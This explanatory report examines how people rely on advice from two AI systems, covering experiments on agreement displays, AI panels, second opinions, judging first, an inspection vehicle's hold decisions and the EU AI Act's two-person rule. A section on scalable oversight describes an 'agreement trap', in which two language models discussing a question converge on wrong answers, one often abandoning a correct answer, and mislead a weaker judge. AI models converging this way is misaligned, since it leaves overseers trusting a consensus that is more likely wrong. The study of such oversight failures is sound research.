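Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices in used-car adverts were reasonable. Everyone received advice from an AI model that had the photographs and the technical details. Half of them also received two separate opinions, one based only on the photographs and one only on the details. The researchers chose the adverts so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two opinions agreed.

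| | Advice only | Advice with both opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions agree: people followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Opinions agree: people rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Opinions differ: people followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Opinions differ: people rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing agreement made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy on those adverts still rose by 3.8 percentage points because the advice was usually right, but they caught a third fewer of its errors. Seeing disagreement had no effect, although the researchers had predicted that it would help most.

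The experiment is an imperfect model of a two-system check. Matching opinions were no more likely to be right than a single opinion, whereas agreement between a tested pair of systems usually does make their advice more likely to be right, so some of the extra trust would be justified. Participants never found out whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn how much to trust agreement. Both opinions also came from the same model, GPT-5.1, and the figures for wrong advice are based on only eight adverts in each group. Even so, the people who saw two matching opinions relied on them without any reason to think they were independent.

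Unanimous panels have a similar effect. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want a second meeting. They answered once, received advice from one, three or five simple AI models that were each right 70% of the time, then gave a final answer. The table shows the average share of correct first answers that people kept when the AI advice, or most of it, was wrong.

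| Task | One AI | Three AIs, two against one | Three AIs, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 56% | 65% | 32% |

When a single AI dissented from the others, people held to their correct answers about as firmly as they did against one adviser, or more firmly. Some of the drop in firmness when all the AIs agreed may have another cause, since cases that mislead all three models are probably harder and people may have been less sure of their first answers. Unanimous advice also made people more willing to give up wrong answers. Three advisers gave better final accuracy than one on two of the three tasks, and five gave no further improvement. When the five split three to two, the advice didn't improve people's accuracy at all. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't test a panel of two, but this result is a poor sign for a pair, where every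 disagreement is an even split.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) provides the best evidence on pairs. It reports three experiments in which people used an AI recommendation to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. When a second opinion always appeared beside the recommendation, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. Accuracy didn't change significantly, and decisions took longer. The results didn't depend on whether people believed the second opinion came from another AI model or from a person. The main obstacle to better accuracy was that the second opinion often contradicted a correct recommendation, as it does in about half of the calls to the inspection vehicle's operator.

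In the third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who did at least once accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. A two-system check can't rely on such requests, because an operator who suspects nothing will not ask.

Lu and colleagues found that disagreement made people more sceptical. Mishra and colleagues found no effect, perhaps because their participants saw two parts of one system and a final verdict. Disagreement by itself did not help people tell right advice from wrong in either study. An alert that reads "the systems disagree" therefore gives the operator a reason to look but little help in deciding.

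The results are a reason to avoid a reassuring display when the two systems agree. If an operator also watches the live picture for errors that both systems share, a green "2 of 2 agree" beside it may make those errors harder to catch. A plainer message would give the tested rate, for example that about 1 in 600 agreed "proceed" answers missed a hazard. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate opinions only when they conflict and explaining what a conflict means for reliability, but they haven't tested either idea.

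### Judging before seeing the answers

An operator who studies the scene and commits to a judgement before seeing either AI answer has at least judged it independently of them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a strict version of this in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI system judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person who has seen no AI advice breaks the tie.

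The team recombined more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets instead of running a new experiment. The datasets covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and spotting faked videos. On average, the separate judgements were right 4.45 percentage points more often than the judgements of people who received the AI's advice, and they were at least slightly more accurate in every dataset. The approach required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

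The average conceals a weakness that matters for remote operation. When the person and the AI disagreed, the results were:

| | Person receives AI advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer follows it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their own first judgement, so they resisted wrong advice well but were bad at accepting correct advice. The tie-breakers sided with the AI far more often, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because a case that misleads an AI system is often hard for people too.

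In about 21% of all cases the AI disagreed with the first person and was right, and in about 13% it disagreed and was wrong. Letting a second person break these ties gains roughly 0.21 × 37 = 7.8 percentage points and loses 0.13 × 33 = 4.3. By this rough calculation, it is no longer worthwhile when accepting a wrong AI answer is more than 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For the inspection vehicle, a wrong "proceed" is hundreds of times as harmful as a wrong "hold", so a second person's vote should not be enough to send it in while a colleague wants to hold.

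It is unclear whether judging first protects an operator who then sees two AI answers. In Berger's data, people who judged first kept 80% of their right answers when a single AI contradicted them, but in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment they kept only 21% to 42% when three AIs all contradicted them. Neither study compared them with people who hadn't judged first. Judging first takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but operators may abandon even a firm first judgement when several systems contradict it.

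### Ways to settle a disagreement

The right method depends on what the systems disagree about. Mirsky and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, while competing proposals call for deliberation. If one system reports a cable and the other doesn't, somebody needs to find out whether there is a cable. If the systems propose two safe routes around it, the vehicle can take either, and calling the operator would waste their time.

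For a question of fact, the screen can show the raw data first. The operator gets the latest image and sonar trace, marks anything that might be an obstacle, and chooses "proceed", "hold" or "can't tell". The screen shows the two systems' answers only after the operator has chosen. The third choice gives the operator an alternative to guessing. If this takes an extra 10 s per call, 398 calls take 66 minutes longer. The method is also limited by the quality of the data, because the operator can't see a thin cable if the image is too coarse to show it.

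Showing both answers with reasons is quicker and can direct the operator to something easily missed, but the evidence that reasons help people catch errors is weak. In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Each explanation supported its own verdict and added no new facts about the car. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale can lead people to accept a recommendation without showing them what it is based on. An outline of the supposed cable on the image gives the operator something to check, unlike a paragraph about "possible obstructions".

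A new measurement is often the best choice because it adds evidence that neither system had. Suppose that during each hold the vehicle makes a slow sonar pass from another angle, which detects 90% of hazards and gives a false echo in 5% of clear cases. Among the 398 disagreements of the pair with shared misses, it produces the following:

| | Hazard | Clear | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
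| Before the sonar pass | 10 | 388 | 2.5% |
| Echo | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| No echo | 1 | 369 | 0.27% |

If the vehicle proceeds on its own when there is no echo and calls the operator only when there is one, the calls fall from 398 to 28. An operator who is right four times in five would then let about 2 of the 9 hazards through, so the vehicle would enter about 18 hazards instead of 17. That is a small loss for a 93% cut in calls, and an operator who gets so few calls, a third of them for real hazards, may well be right more often. At the costs assumed earlier, though, even a 0.27% risk is too high, and the vehicle should skip the weld or take another reading.

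These figures assume that the sonar pass doesn't miss the same hazards that the AI systems had trouble identifying. A second photograph from the same spot would be a poor substitute because it could miss them too. As with repeated runs of an AI system, the designer has to set a limit in advance on new measurements.

### Letting the two systems discuss it

Two language models can also exchange arguments until they agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), using two pairs of models and 620 difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept only questions that the models in a pair had answered differently, with one of them right. In each of up to five rounds, both models identified the point causing their disagreement, then kept their answer or adopted the other's. A weaker AI model, standing in for a person who knows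 less than the systems, read the exchange and gave the final answer.

The comparison included a debate, in which each model had to defend its first answer throughout, and a version in which the judge read the two models' separate arguments. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
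| Judge without help | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Discussion | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always the better model of the pair | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Discussion clearly beat debate. On average it also beat separate arguments, though it did worse than them for one of the pairs, and it did slightly worse on average than simply following the better model. An operator can do that if a paired test has shown which system is usually right when the two disagree, but always following the primary would make the second system pointless.

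The judges in this study were weak AI models. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strengths, discussion beat debate only with the weakest and trailed it by about three points with the stronger ones. A skilled operator might likewise learn more from two opposing cases than from a single agreed one, but the study didn't test people.

Discussion does the most to reduce the two systems' independence. The models reached agreement on 607 of the 619 questions with a full discussion available, and one of the judges adopted the agreed answer in all but two of those 607. More than a third of the agreed answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap and warn that it could lead people to rely too heavily on the result. In some of these agreements, one model gave way to the other. In the rounds the researchers analysed, GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer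 86% of the time, and 36% of its moves were from a right answer to a wrong one.

Such a discussion may replace a disagreement, which is a useful warning, with an agreement that looks like any other but is far more likely to be wrong than the tested rate suggests. The comparator should therefore use only the answers that the systems gave separately, and the vehicle should stay in its hold whatever they conclude together. The operator can treat the discussion as advice, with both original answers still on the screen. Running the discussion on temporary copies of the models is also safer, because if the working systems kept a record of it, each would carry the other's arguments into the next approach.

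### Where the law requires two people

Some decisions need human confirmation even when two AI systems agree. As Gaube and colleagues note, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Article 14(5) adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a drone's video with a database. Whoever uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

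The two-person rule doesn't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. The package postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Article 14, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives it for Annex III systems.

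From then on, a security company that flies a drone with two face-recognition systems will still need two people to verify each match it wants to act on, unless the exception applies. Agreement between the systems does not replace either person. The two people must also verify the match separately. If one guard studies the match and a colleague clicks "confirm" based on the guard's opinion, only one person has verified it.
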